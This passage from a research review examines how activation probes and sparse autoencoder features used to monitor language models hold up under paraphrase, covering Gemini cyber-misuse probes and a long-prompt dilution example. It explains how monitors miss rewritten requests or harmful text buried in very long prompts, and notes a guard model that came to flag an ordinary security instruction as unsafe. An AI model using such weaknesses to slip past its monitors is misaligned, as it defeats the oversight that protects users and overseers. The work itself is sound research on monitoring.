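| Answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Hidden states | 38.1% | 88.3% |

In Gemma 3 4B, training on answers moved the hidden states for the two prompts further apart, so consistent behaviour is no evidence that the model has learned to represent the two prompts the same way. Matching hidden states is also harder when the prompts differ in grammar. Irpan and colleagues matched hidden states only on the tokens that both prompts shared at the end, because matching every token made training unstable. A sentence and its noun-phrase version may share almost no tokens at the end.

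Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that the best place to enforce consistency depends on the problem. Training on answers reduced every new problem they studied. Training on internal activity helped with some, made one worse, and in one variant damaged the model's harmless behaviour.

A model's moral judgment can get worse even as its verdicts become more consistent. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to write moral arguments that the model itself judged to be good. After training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often. The training rewarded argument quality,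 not consistency, so the study doesn't show that consistency training causes this decline.

### Removing grammar from the hidden state

Instead of retraining the model, a researcher can subtract grammatical information from its hidden states before applying a probe. Acevedo and colleagues had some success with this, but in one of their controls, subtracting the average vector of the wrong grammatical pattern also reduced the similarity between sentences with the same grammar, especially in the middle layers. So some of what the method removes in those layers isn't specific to the sentence's own grammar. A monitor would also have to identify each sentence's grammatical pattern before subtracting the right vector.

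Averaging over tokens is simpler and reduced the influence of grammar in Acevedo and colleagues' short sentences, but it can fail badly on long texts. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful request of 100 tokens that each score 10, and 900,000 other tokens that each score −0.1. The average over the whole prompt is about −0.099, almost the same as it would be without the request, while the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens is 10.

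### Probes built for deployed models

Google DeepMind had this problem while developing probes for Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each classifier missed:

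| Classifier | Short, direct requests | Requests rewritten by another model | Requests inside very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 14% | 48% | 99% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 10% | 43% | 88% |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten tokens | 9% | 42% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 9% | 21% | 6% |

Averaging over short windows nearly eliminated the failures on long prompts but barely reduced those on rewritten requests. The rewriting changed the context of a request as well as its grammar, so the 42% does not measure sensitivity to grammar. The miss rates also reflect a threshold set to limit false alarms, because the researchers counted one on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

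Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many rewritten requests as the selected probe, which suggests that much of the loss was avoidable. A language model is too expensive to run on every input, so Kramár and colleagues also tried sending it only the inputs with uncertain probe scores. Passing on about 8% of inputs gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

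A newer probe from Reflection AI reads every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained it on more than a million labelled passages. At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that monitored the text. Counting flagged attacks as blocked cut the estimated success rate of a set of adaptive attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%. The researchers replayed attacks that had targeted the underlying model, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe. The results show that a probe with enough varied training data can outperform a text monitor, but they don't isolate the effect of paraphrase or translation.

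### Do sparse autoencoder features stay active?

A monitor can also track a single sparse autoencoder feature, such as one labelled "harmful request". Such a label is based only on texts that activate the feature, so those texts can't show which harmful requests don't activate it.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such failures. For each feature, they had a language model write ten texts similar to some that had activated the feature, then measured how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B that had seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Most features did well, but the test is easier than paraphrase because a similar text can repeat the key word, as when a "watermelon" feature is tested on new sentences about watermelons. The researchers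 also had to exclude most features in the largest autoencoders, and the ones left were probably simpler.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested actual paraphrases using autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. In GPT-2, an old and small model, features that were active on at least half of all inputs nearly always stayed active when the input was paraphrased. This is unsurprising for features that are active so often, and such features can't reveal much about cruelty. Features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs are more useful for monitoring, and they stayed active 65% of the time when k was 32 but only 50% when k was 128.

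The cutoff is the main cause. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 6, 4, 2.1 and 2.0, with the cruelty feature at 2.1. If a paraphrase lowers its score to 2.0 and raises the fourth feature's to 2.1, the cruelty feature switches off even though its score has hardly changed. In GPT-2, the features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6%. A monitor could avoid some of these failures by reading a feature's score before the cutoff is applied.

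Huang and colleagues instead trained the autoencoder so that features active on a text would stay above the cutoff on its paraphrase. On new texts, the share of rare features that stayed active rose from 47% to 56% in GPT-2. It rose by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where it was already 93%, and did not rise in Gemma 2 9B.

Even the GPT-2 gain may have little to do with meaning. Across active features in general, the share that stayed active on a true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the gap between that share and the share that stayed active on an unrelated text's paraphrase rose only from 0.238 to 0.248. Most of the improvement therefore came from features that stayed active regardless of what the next text was about. The researchers also averaged each text's tokens before testing the features, so a monitor that reads single tokens could behave differently.

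Training the autoencoder more than once may help find better features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that features that differ between training runs are more likely to track spelling, punctuation or capital letters, while those that recur are more likely to track how words function in context. But recurring features can still track syntax, so they need the paraphrase test too.

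### When form should matter

It is useful for a probe to give the same result across rewordings when the change in grammar makes no moral difference. For example, a hospital that searches staff messages for reports of abuse should find "She abused the patient", "The patient was abused by her" and "her abuse of the patient". A probe that misses the last form, a noun phrase, could leave a patient at risk.

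The same invariance does harm if the hospital uses the probe to decide whom to investigate. "Did she abuse the patient?" is only a question, "She did not abuse the patient" is a denial, and "The patient abused her" accuses the patient. A probe insensitive to mood, negation and agency would classify all three as accusations against her. If it were also insensitive to tense, it couldn't distinguish abuse that someone can still prevent from abuse that has already happened.

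Automatic paraphrasing can build this mistake into training or testing. Pinneri and Louizos used a language model to decide which rewordings preserved the meaning. On a standard test set, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the human standard for close similarity, although stricter filtering raised that figure. One of their example pairs is "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", but the second still allows people with permission to enter. Llama Guard 3 8B gave the two instructions safety scores of 0.21 and 0.90 before consistency training, and 0.12 and 0.44 afterwards. The model was more consistent, but it now classified the second, an ordinary security instruction, as unsafe.

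It is safer to use one probe to identify the topic in any form and separate probes for negation, tense, mood and the person responsible. The monitor can then combine their outputs as each decision requires. The separate probes need the same crossed tests, since a negation probe trained only on sentences about abuse might detect abuse rather than negation.

The whole system needs testing with both rewordings that should leave its decision unchanged and edits that should change it. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) did both with medical cases and three frontier models. The researchers first paraphrased the phrases that expressed a patient's values, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. Decisions changed less than 9% of the time on average, which was not detectably more than the 3% seen when identical text was repeated. Because a model that ignored the patient's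 values would also pass this test, the researchers' second test reversed the values, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B. Decisions then changed far more often.
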